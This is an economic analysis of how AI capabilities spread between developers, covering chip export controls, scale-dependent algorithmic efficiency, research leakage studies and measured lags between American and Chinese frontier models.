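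## Technology in machines and technology in knowledge: AI chips and algorithms

A developer that downloads a rival's model or copies its training method still needs chips. The equations so far treat technology as a single stock of ideas, so they work badly if a follower can get the ideas but not the machines. It is therefore important to distinguish embodied technology, such as a chip, from disembodied technology, such as a training method.

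### Measuring progress by the price of machines

In 1957 the economist Robert Solow proposed measuring technological progress by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which became the standard measure. His method assumed that progress makes old machines more productive at the same rate as new ones. Three years later he called this assumption striking and wrote that it was "as if all technical progress were something like time-and-motion study", a better way of organising the same equipment.

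Some progress does work like that. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, describe an American cotton mill that added no equipment between 1836 and 1856, but whose output per hour still grew by 2.3% a year. But many improvements need a new machine, and Solow's 1960 model puts all progress into new equipment. The capital stock *k* changes by

dk/dt = q · i − δ · k

where *i* is spending on new equipment and δ is the share of the stock that wears out each year. The term *q* is how much equipment a unit of spending buys, counted by what the equipment can do. It rises as engineers design better machines, but a firm that buys nothing gains nothing from that.

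Economists can't observe *q* directly, but in a competitive market the price of equipment relative to consumer goods equals 1/*q*, so they can estimate progress from falling prices after adjusting them for quality. The Cleveland Fed's *How Much of Economic Growth Is Fueled by Investment-Specific Technological Progress* (1999) compares an IBM mainframe that cost $4.7 million in 1970 with a PC that cost under $1,000 in 1999. The price of a computer fell by a factor of about 4,700, but the PC was 13 times as fast, so the price of computing speed fell by a factor of about 62,000.

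Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, used this approach to split postwar American growth and attributed the major part of it to better equipment. Greenwood and Jovanovic's version of the calculation uses the formula

g_y = (g_z + α_e · g_q) / (1 − α_e − α_s)

Here g_y is the growth of output per unit of labour, g_q is progress in equipment and g_z is disembodied progress, which helps old and new machines equally. The exponents α_e and α_s are the shares of income that go to equipment and buildings, which Greenwood and Jovanovic set at 0.17 and 0.13. They put progress in equipment at 4% a year and disembodied progress at 0.38%. Better equipment then adds about 0.97 percentage points to yearly growth and disembodied progress about 0.54. Greenwood and Jovanovic report that the two account for 63% and 35% of growth.

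The Cleveland Fed article attributes only 37% of growth to equipment, 15% to buildings and 48% to disembodied progress. It uses a slower fall in equipment prices, 3.2% a year, and also counts progress in buildings. It infers that progress from office rents, which are about 1.5% lower for each year of a building's age. So embodied technology seems to account for more than half of growth, but the share depends a good deal on the price series and on what counts as a machine.

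Firms don't get the full benefit of new machines as soon as they buy them. Greenwood and Jovanovic found that adjusting equipment for quality made the slowdown in American productivity after 1973 look even worse, because firms had used more capital than the usual figures showed to produce the same output. They suggested that firms needed time to adopt computers and learn to use them. In their simulation of a switch to faster-improving equipment, productivity takes about 30 years to return to its old path, or about 20 if no learning is needed.

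### Few countries make the machines

Ten countries make almost 80% of the world's capital goods (machinery and other production equipment). In *Trade in capital goods* (2001), Eaton and Kortum point out that the few countries that do most of the world's research also export most of its equipment. They attribute about 25% of the differences in productivity between countries to differences in the relative price of equipment, and about half of that to trade barriers. Ana Maria Santacreu estimates that developing countries get about 65% of their embodied growth from adopting foreign technology through traded goods.

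The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns. The United States has used this concentration against China. In October 2022 it began to require licences for exporting advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to China. The rules have changed several times since. In April 2025, for example, Washington stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and a few months later allowed them again.

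A government can do this with chips because they are rival goods. A chip training one developer's model can't train another's at the same time, and a customs officer can stop it at a border. A follower under export controls can buy older chips, buy smuggled ones or make its own. In Solow's equation, the first two options lower *q*, the amount of computing each dollar buys.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that the computing power per dollar of machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years. At that rate, a developer that can buy only four-year-old designs, at their original prices, gets a quarter as much computing for its money. But existing chips keep running, so controls on new ones widen the gap over several years of purchases.

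A country that makes its own chips doesn't have to import them, but it needs to know how to make them, and much of that knowledge is tacit. Keller reports that the multinational companies in Teece's study spent an average of almost 20% of project costs on transferring technology to their own subsidiaries, and 36% in machinery. A country trying to build a chip industry against the wishes of the leading firms should expect to pay more than that and wait longer.

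Controls on chips are also weaker than controls on computing, because a developer can rent chips in another country over the internet without moving them across the border. Trained models pose another problem, because producing one takes an enormous amount of computing, but the result is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Pilz and colleagues note that when a leader releases a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, others avoid the investment needed to train it. They still need chips to run it for many users and to train a successor.

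### The same efficiency gain on small and large budgets

Algorithms are harder to hold back than chips because they leak by many routes. It might seem that small developers benefit most when an efficient new algorithm gets out, since they are shortest of computing power, or compute. Pilz and colleagues explain why the largest developers may keep their lead anyway. They write the performance *p* of a model as

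p = f_a(f_h(i))

where *i* is spending on training, f_h is the amount of computation that the money buys and f_a is the performance that algorithms get out of that computation. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

An improvement in AI chips or algorithms has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. Training a program to recognise pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the biggest, buys a better model. So existing capabilities spread to smaller developers while the developers with the biggest budgets move on to new capabilities. Pilz and colleagues adapted this argument from a 2020 paper by Tucker and others about algorithms that need less data.

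In the basic version, every developer spends a constant amount, gets every improvement at the same time and uses only models it trains itself. The first two assumptions favor followers, because yearly investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies, which also keep many algorithms secret and sometimes design their own chips. The third assumption puts followers at a disadvantage, because in practice they can use models that leaders release or sell access to.

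Followers also catch up if the leader runs out of room to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so another efficiency gain would barely improve the best ones. But in contests such as financial trading or lawsuits, having a slightly better model can be enough to win most of the rewards.

Pilz and colleagues drew their curves only as illustrations and made no claim about the slopes. But the slopes determine whether an algorithm that everybody shares leaves the leader's advantage unchanged or increases it.

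### Algorithms that need scale

AI researchers usually measure algorithmic progress the way Solow measured technology, as whatever the other inputs can't explain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the conventional equation:

C = A · T

*C* is a model's capability, *T* is the compute used to train it and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. In logarithms, *T* and *A* add up, so a forecaster can estimate a growth rate for each and combine them. Using this kind of measure, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

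Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that factor of 22,000 came from. They took a small modern model, swapped out its improvements one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding other people's estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still gave less than a factor of 100.

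They then trained models of different sizes in two designs. One was the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, and the other was the transformer, which replaced it after 2017. In both, the error in predicting text falls with compute according to a power law:

reducible error = B · T^(−α)

Reducible error is the part that more training can remove, and *B* is a constant. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. A higher exponent means that each doubling of compute helps more, so the transformer's advantage grows as compute increases. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

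Extending these curves to 2023 budgets gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes give much larger gains to developers with a lot of compute.

That is why the embodied and disembodied parts of AI progress don't simply add up. The same algorithms improve efficiency by a factor of less than 100 on a small compute budget and by a factor of thousands on a large one, so there is no single value of *A* to combine with *T*. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a series of ever larger modern transformers becomes 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but it is always exactly twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its algorithmic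 progress against that baseline is zero.

The 3,360 figure is very uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the result depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. Making that difference a quarter smaller reduces the total to 485, while making it a quarter larger raises the total to almost 36,000. The finding that the advantage grows with scale is more certain, because it already appears within the range tested.

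They may even have understated it, because they counted mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other papers that estimate the gain at 7 and 20 times and found that it rises with compute. It is much less clear whether gains also rise with compute in the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text, such as trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Forethought thinks they probably do, because a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from its successes, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

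### Two developers with the same algorithms

Suppose two developers share every algorithm immediately, but one has five times as much compute as the other. If C = A · T, the gap is always five to one, because a better algorithm multiplies both developers' results by the same number.

With the measured exponents, the gap grows when both developers switch from LSTMs to transformers. We can measure each developer's result by the compute an LSTM would need to match it. A transformer trained with compute *T* matches an LSTM whose compute is proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or about T^1.39. The gap is five to one while both developers use LSTMs. After both switch, it is 5^1.39, or about 9.3 to one, even though neither has bought more chips or kept an algorithm secret.

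Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme case for comparison:

C = min(A, T) · T

In this version, an algorithm helps only a developer with enough compute to use it. If the smaller developer has one unit of compute and the larger one has five, their capabilities are 1 and 5 when *A* is 1. When *A* rises to 5, the smaller developer's capability stays at 1, while the larger one's rises to 25.

| How algorithms work | Gap with old algorithms | Gap with new algorithms |
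|---|---|---|
| Same gain at every scale | 5 | 5 |
| Measured exponents, LSTM to transformer | 5 | 9.3 |
| Extreme case | 5 | 25 |

These ratios can make the gap between the developers seem larger than it is. In every row, the smaller developer would catch up with the larger one if it had five times as much compute. Its reducible prediction error is also only about 11% higher than the larger developer's with LSTMs, and about 16% higher with transformers.

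The time the smaller developer needs to reach the larger one's current level may be more useful for a forecast. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 2.8-fold. If algorithms work equally well at every scale, the smaller developer can catch up through both more compute and better algorithms. At the other extreme, the measured efficiency gains come entirely from running known algorithms at larger scale, so only more compute closes the gap.

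| | Gains independent of scale | Gains entirely dependent on scale |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's compute grows 4.1-fold a year | 8 months | 14 months |
| Follower's compute is frozen | 19 months | Never |

While the follower can keep buying chips, its lag in the second column is less than twice its lag in the first. But if an embargo freezes its compute, shared algorithms bring it to the leader's current level in about a year and a half in the first column, while in the second it never reaches that level, however many algorithms it copies.

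The truth is probably somewhere in between. Forethought used figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to calculate that efficiency doubled about every 13 months for a developer whose compute stayed fixed at a fairly low level, compared with about every seven months when compute grew as it actually did. At 13 months per doubling, the follower with frozen compute would need about two and a half years. It could take even longer, because almost all of the gain at fixed compute came from the switch to transformers, which a follower can make only once.

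### What a shortage of chips does to the value of ideas

If algorithmic gains depend on scale, export controls limit a follower's compute and also make each algorithm it copies less valuable. The follower also has more trouble telling which algorithms to copy because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, a technique that works very well at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test. A leader therefore loses less when an algorithm leaks to a rival with few chips than to one with many.

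A takeoff forecast therefore needs at least two diffusion rates. The rate for chips depends on trade, factories and government policy, while the rate for algorithms depends on how knowledge spreads. The forecast must also make the value of an algorithm on arrival depend on how much compute the follower has. A single arrival rate ε, as in Eaton and Kortum's model, would miss this because an idea in that model has the same quality in every country.

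But past data may overstate how much algorithms need scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large budgets because their budgets were growing. Few people had a reason to look hard for algorithms that make the most of a small budget, though academic laboratories are a partial exception. A follower under a long embargo can't buy more chips, so it has a very strong reason to look. If such algorithms exist, exponents measured while compute was growing rapidly would be a poor guide to the follower's progress.

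*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also gives a more optimistic forecast for developers with small budgets. In its model, they catch up with the frontier in the long run, even if progress raises the scaling exponent. If leaders keep more of their advances secret, catching up could take much longer, but it still happens as long as some algorithmic progress reaches everyone.

This is possible partly because returns to compute diminish. If the transformer's power law holds well beyond the range of the experiments, a developer with 10²² operations of training compute has a reducible error of about 0.78, compared with 0.90 for one with a fifth as much. If both get 100 times as much compute, the errors fall to about 0.50 and 0.59. The smaller developer's error is still 16% higher, but the absolute difference has shrunk by a third. People may not notice the remaining difference when writing an email,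 but it could still matter in a contest such as a cyberattack against a well-defended network.

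## How research knowledge passes between competitors

Competing AI developers rarely get a new algorithm at the same time. Countries' adoption lags can't be used to estimate the delay between them, because those lags measure how long a country takes to start using a technology, not how long a competitor takes to replicate it. Most economic research on how competitors copy each other covers manufacturers and uses surveys and patents.

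### What rivals learn and how soon

The best-known figures come from the economist Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), which used data from 100 American firms that did a lot of research. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what a finished product was and how it worked within about a year.

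A firm may know how a competitor's product works and still have work to do before it can make a copy. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a 1981 study in which he, Schwartz and Wagner measured how much time and money that work takes. The study covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. Competitors had already copied 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated what it would take to copy the other 14. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original development and took about 70% as long.

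The cost ratio varied widely and was either below 40% or above 90% for about half the products. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that its rivals lacked. Patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%, and competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

The 65% figure also understates how much an imitator saves on research, because it includes spending on factories, equipment and marketing. If those made up half of the innovator's costs and the imitator had to pay them in full, the imitator would spend only 30% as much as the innovator on everything else. An AI developer that copies a training method likewise has to pay for its own training run.

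Mansfield counted the imitator's time from the start of its own research, so the 70% is not the lag between the two products. Suppose the innovator takes *D* months from first research to launch. A rival hears about the project after *L* months, starts immediately and needs a fraction *r* of the innovator's time. Then

lag = L + r·D − D

If *D* is 36, *L* is 15 and *r* is 0.7, the rival launches only about four months after the innovator. If the rival instead starts when the product goes on sale, it launches about 25 months after the innovator. An early leak can therefore matter more than fast copying. However, a rival that starts before the product is on sale has no finished product to take apart, so it may need more than 70% of the innovator's development time.

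*Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) used a 2014 survey that put Mansfield's questions to small and medium-sized firms in Flanders, northern Belgium. Of 423 firms that did research, 65% said important research decisions had leaked to competitors, and 46% said a competitor had copied their products or processes. Leaks took 14.9 months on average, and imitation took 19.0 months from the product's launch.

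Their data also allow a rough check on the constant arrival rate in Eaton and Kortum's model. The table compares the firms' answers with those a constant rate would produce, given the same averages.

| Time taken | Leaks, reported | Leaks, constant rate | Imitation, reported | Imitation, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 10% | 33% | 11% | 27% |
| 6 to 12 months | 32% | 22% | 14% | 20% |
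| 12 to 18 months | 28% | 15% | 31% | 14% |
| 18 months or more | 30% | 30% | 43% | 39% |

Far fewer leaks happened in the first six months than a constant rate would imply. Of the decisions that eventually leaked, 10% leaked in the first six months, but almost half of those still secret after a year leaked in the next six months. Imitation has the same pattern. This suggests that the chance of a leak rises with time, though the evidence is thin. Only 82 firms answered the question about when leaks happened, which they found hard to estimate even roughly, and only 97 answered the one about imitation. Firms may also have discovered some leaks long after they happened.

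The average is very close to Mansfield's, even though email and the web had arrived in the meantime. The two samples are too different for a precise comparison, but the similarity fits Kokotajlo's guess that leaks won't speed up much when research does. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen also found more leaks at firms with more outside consultants working on site, but no significant effect of patents, which are public.

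### What patent citations can show

Patent citations allow economists to study millions of inventions instead of a few hundred. The citations help define what a new patent doesn't cover. Inventors applying for an American patent have to disclose the relevant earlier inventions they know of, and the patent examiner can add others. A citation therefore shows that an earlier invention is a technical ancestor of the new one, but not that the new one's inventor knew of it.

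Jaffe and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Flows of Knowledge from Universities and Federal Labs*, followed citations to about 137,000 patents held by American companies, universities and government laboratories. They described the chance that a later patent cites an earlier one with

p(t) = α · e^(−β₁t) · (1 − e^(−β₂t))

Here *t* is the number of years since the earlier patent was granted, and α sets how often a given group of inventors cites it. The middle factor represents knowledge going out of date, and the last factor represents knowledge spreading.

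One year after an American patent was granted, foreign inventors were 42% to 56% less likely than Americans to cite it. After 20 years the gap had shrunk to between 20% and 36% for most countries, but Japanese inventors were still 56% less likely to cite it.

Jaffe and Trajtenberg's basic estimate of β₂ is about 0.0000039 a year, which would imply an average lag of roughly 260,000 years if β₂ were the arrival rate ε. The estimate is so small because it has to account for how rarely any one patent cites any other. In practice, changing β₂ only raises or lowers the whole curve, as changing α does, so their effects can't be separated in the data. Citations peak about five years after the grant, but the timing of that peak depends almost entirely on β₁, the rate at which inventions go out of date, so it doesn't measure how long rivals take to learn about them.

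Comparisons between kinds of knowledge or between places are more useful, because some of these problems affect both sides of the comparison. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, found that the most common citation lag between firms was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for patented technology from the same companies. They attribute the faster spread of science to its rewards for publishing first.

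National borders also slow the spread of knowledge less than they used to. In *International Knowledge Flows*, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (1998) studied patents from the United States, Japan, Britain, France and Germany. They found that inventors were typically 30% to 80% more likely to cite a patent from their own country than a foreign one, and cited it sooner. In *Is distance dying at last?*, Griffith, Lee and Van Reenen (2011) used over two million citations to show that this difference in speed shrank between 1975 and 1999, though less in pharmaceuticals and information technology. WIPO found that foreign citations took 12% longer than domestic ones in 1988, but that the difference had essentially disappeared by 2020.

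WIPO concludes that geography no longer meaningfully slows the flow of knowledge. This finding covers only citations that occur, and many countries make few of them. WIPO also studied new combinations of existing technologies and found that American inventors reuse 70% of those from China within five years, while Chinese inventors reuse less than 5% of those from the United States. *The changing geography of the international diffusion of technological knowledge* (2026), a background paper for WIPO, likewise finds that a few advanced economies remain the main hubs and that weak capabilities hold many regions back.

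The 5% figure is hard to reconcile with how quickly Chinese developers have matched American AI models, and patents are probably a poor guide to AI. Developers publish many AI methods in papers or keep them secret, so patent citations miss them. Citations also start too late to capture early leaks. Before 2000, the American patent office kept applications secret until it granted a patent, and by then the firms Mansfield studied would often have lost their secrets already.

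### How AI methods reach rivals

The simplest route is a published paper. In March 2022 DeepMind published a study, usually called Chinchilla after its model, which showed that developers were making language models too large and training them on too little text. Meta's researchers drew on this finding for LLaMA, released in February 2023. The version with 13 billion parameters beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most tests.

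People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it, according to Buck and Anders (2026) in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research. A publication date can therefore be a poor guide to when a lab's closest rivals learned of a result.

People can take a method to a competitor even if nobody publishes it. In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. He founded Anthropic with several colleagues, including Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's first author. Anthropic released its chatbot Claude in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. The founders had experience training very large models, which a reader of the GPT-3 paper didn't have, but they still needed money, chips and more than two years to release Claude.

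A rival can also train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation, without any contact with the people who built the original. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and replies, then trained Meta's smallest LLaMA model on them. The result, Alpaca, cost under $600 and did about as well as OpenAI's model in a small blind comparison. In May 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that models trained this way copied ChatGPT's style much better than its factual accuracy.

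Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, passes on some of the original model's abilities but little of its developer's knowledge of how to build it. Buck and Anders think developers of openly released models have probably relied on it substantially. If so, those developers' algorithms are further behind the frontier than their models' test scores suggest, and they would find it harder to keep up if they lost access to the leading models' outputs.

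Sometimes competitors need only learn that something works. Google had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Google already had the technology and learned from ChatGPT mainly how many people wanted to use it. According to Buck and Anders, even OpenAI's staff hadn't expected so much demand.

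Research knowledge can also pass between competitors through theft. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies.

### From o1 to R1

Several of these routes may have helped spread reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's first was o1. Buck and Anders trace it back to at least November 2023, when it was known as Q*, and say OpenAI kept it secret for ten months. The press reported the name that November, but not how the method worked.

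On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it said it had trained with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. It published charts showing that the model did better on a hard mathematics contest with more training and more time to reason. But it didn't explain the training method in detail, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Competitors therefore learned that the approach worked, roughly what kind of training it used and that more computing power improved the results.

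DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after the preview of o1. The full version, R1, followed on 20 January 2025, and DeepSeek published its parameters and a paper on how it worked. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the same contest, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1, released in December. DeepSeek had matched o1's score a little over four months after o1's preview and less than seven weeks after its full release.

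The central method in the paper is fairly simple. The model answers each question several times, and each answer gets a reward *r*, mainly for being correct. Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The strength of the push is

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

This avoids the need for a second large model to estimate how good each answer is. DeepSeek also described approaches that had failed, including rewarding individual reasoning steps and searching through a tree of possible steps. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used similar methods, so this part of the paper may have saved other developers a lot of effort.

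It's hard to say how much of R1 came from OpenAI. DeepSeek had published the formula above in February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview, in a paper on a mathematics model. Alibaba released a reasoning model in November 2024, and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, described a method similar to DeepSeek's in the same week that R1 came out. Several groups were probably working on the idea already, though the news about o1 may have persuaded them to spend more on it. The few months between o1 and R1 therefore don't measure how long a secret took to leak.

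OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many of them. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it from the product. DeepSeek could still have learned from final answers or from other OpenAI models, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much it did.

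Mansfield's ratio of imitation time to innovation time is just as uncertain here. OpenAI took at least ten months, counting from the first press reports of Q* in November 2023 to the preview. If DeepSeek started when the preview came out, it took about four months, and the ratio is 0.4. If it started with the February 2024 paper, it took about 11 months, and the ratio is above one. OpenAI must have started before the press reports, which would lower both ratios.

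The basic idea spread much faster once DeepSeek had published it. On 24 January, four days after R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reported reproducing the effect in a small model playing a number game, for under $30. This was far easier than building R1, but it shows that researchers needed little beyond a clear description to get an experiment working.

### What slows the spread

AI developers now publish less than they used to. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back important papers on generative AI for six months.

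But a developer can protect only its own copy of a secret. If *n* developers know a method and each reveals it at the rate *h*, the average wait until one of them does so is

average wait = 1/(n·h)

With *h* at 0.5 a year, a secret known to one developer lasts two years on average, but a secret known to four developers who act independently lasts an average of only six months. OpenAI's silence about o1 lost much of its value once DeepSeek found a working method and published it.

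Companies also limit what their own staff know. Buck and Anders estimate that a technical employee at an AI company learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't, so someone who leaves takes only part of the company's knowledge. Noncompete agreements can delay the transfer of that knowledge to a competitor. California doesn't enforce these agreements, but *Business Insider* reports that Google DeepMind has used them in Britain to keep some staff from joining rivals for up to a year.

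Rumours get around some of these barriers. Buck and Anders report that some AI companies are good at tracking gossip about their competitors, and that people at one company often know a good deal about another. They have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about training models to reason with reinforcement learning. If that is true, even the leading company underestimated its lead.

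Tacit know-how is harder to pass on through rumours. Even with R1, DeepSeek released the parameters and a detailed paper but not the training data or code. Within days, the AI company Hugging Face started a project, Open-R1, to rebuild the missing pieces. For an inexperienced team, filling such gaps could make copying as costly as inventing, as it was for one in seven of Mansfield's products.

### How far ahead an insider is

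Buck and Anders estimated the value of everything an AI company keeps to itself. They asked how many months of future knowledge an outside researcher would need to receive today for it to be as useful as joining a leading AI company. Their median guess is 2.5 months. This is mainly Buck's judgement, and it is similar to the median view of the company staff he asked, though he did not carry out a proper survey.

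Buck's estimate is also for someone who already hears rumours and talks to company researchers all the time, so most outsiders would gain more than he would from joining a company. He was judging how useful the information is for making AI go well, not for building a rival model. He considers algorithmic details the least important inside information for that purpose, but a competitor might value them most. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 2.5 months as the time a training method takes to leak.

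The number is small partly because companies now release models soon after finishing them. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release, and Buck and Anders doubt that it could wait that long today. Anthropic held back its Mythos model but still published test results about a month after starting to use the model internally. The faster developers release their models, the more rivals learn from the products themselves. At the speed of leaks Mansfield measured, a project that takes ten months would be on sale before it leaked.

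Buck and Anders expect insiders' advantage to shrink further in the near term, but think it could grow a lot if AI systems start to speed up AI research. A company confident of its lead would have less reason to release its best models, and its staff might stop gossiping. Each month of secrecy would also hide more progress. If research ran ten times as fast, an insider's 2.5-month lead would equal about two years of progress at today's pace.

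## How long rivals take to match frontier AI models

Outsiders rarely find out when a method leaks from one AI company to another, but they can test the models that each company releases. If a Chinese model released in December does as well as the best American model did in May, Chinese developers are about seven months behind. Estimates of the replication lag in AI mostly come from comparisons like this, and those for 2026 range from less than two months to nine months.

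### Reading a lag off a capability curve

Epoch AI compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The method comes from school testing, where statisticians estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is at the same time. In its simplest form, the probability that a model solves a task is

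p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance. The ECI also allows for how sharply each benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, as the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains. Two models can therefore have comparable scores even if they took partly different tests.

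Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models have lagged the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. To find the lag on a given day, it takes the best Chinese model available and looks up the last date on which the best American model was no better. The lag is the time since that date. Scores within one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) count as equal. The average covers every day from 2023 for which Epoch AI could calculate a lag.

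A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released it in March 2023. This lag partly reflects how hard GPT-4 was for anyone to match, including other American companies. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, while the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

A developer can stay ahead for much longer than any one of its models can. OpenAI had the highest score from the release of o3 in April 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro seven months later, because OpenAI kept beating its own records.

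Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were an average of four months behind closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its October 2025 study, which went back to January 2023, put that lag at three months. This is odd because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet the Chinese lag over almost the same period was seven months.

One reason is that Meta's Llama models were open-weight but not Chinese. On Epoch AI's later scores, Llama 3.1 matched GPT-4o after ten weeks, while the first Chinese model to do so took four months. The rule for deciding when a follower has caught up also matters, as the 2026 figures below show.

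The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5. CAISI fitted the equation above to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

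A lag of eight months can mean a large gap in capability. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released one day before V4 Pro, scored 460 points higher on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, with GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 was released in June and GPT-5.2 the previous December, a lag of six months. The ECI gives similar results. V4 Pro scores less than a point below GPT-5, and GLM-5.2 is roughly seven months behind. The two methods share some benchmarks, so they aren't fully independent, but their agreement makes a lag of six to eight months in mid-2026 fairly credible.

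### Eight points and four months

Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models seem to contradict each other. From January to May 2026 the best open model was on average 8 ECI points behind the best closed one, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The time gap should therefore be

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

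and not four. Epoch AI describes 8 points as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch AI's generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI resamples them many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as level with an older closed model if the open one scores higher in at least 5% of these samples, even though it may very probably be worse. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher instead raises the average lag from four months to six.

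The remaining difference of about a month is unsurprising. At 14 points a year, the confidence interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to a lag of six to nine and a half months, and a smooth yearly rate only approximates a frontier that advances in jumps.

The 5% rule also makes the lag look shorter when scores are noisier, because a weak model then beats a strong one in more of the samples. If Epoch AI reduced the noise by running more benchmarks, the measured lag could grow without any change in the models. Six or seven months is the better figure for most takeoff forecasts.

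### How long each record lasted

Epoch AI's dated scores, which run to mid-August 2026, can be used to calculate the replication lag more directly. The table shows the time from the release of a record-setting American model to the release of the first Chinese model to score at least as high.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
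| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by mid-August | Over 5 |

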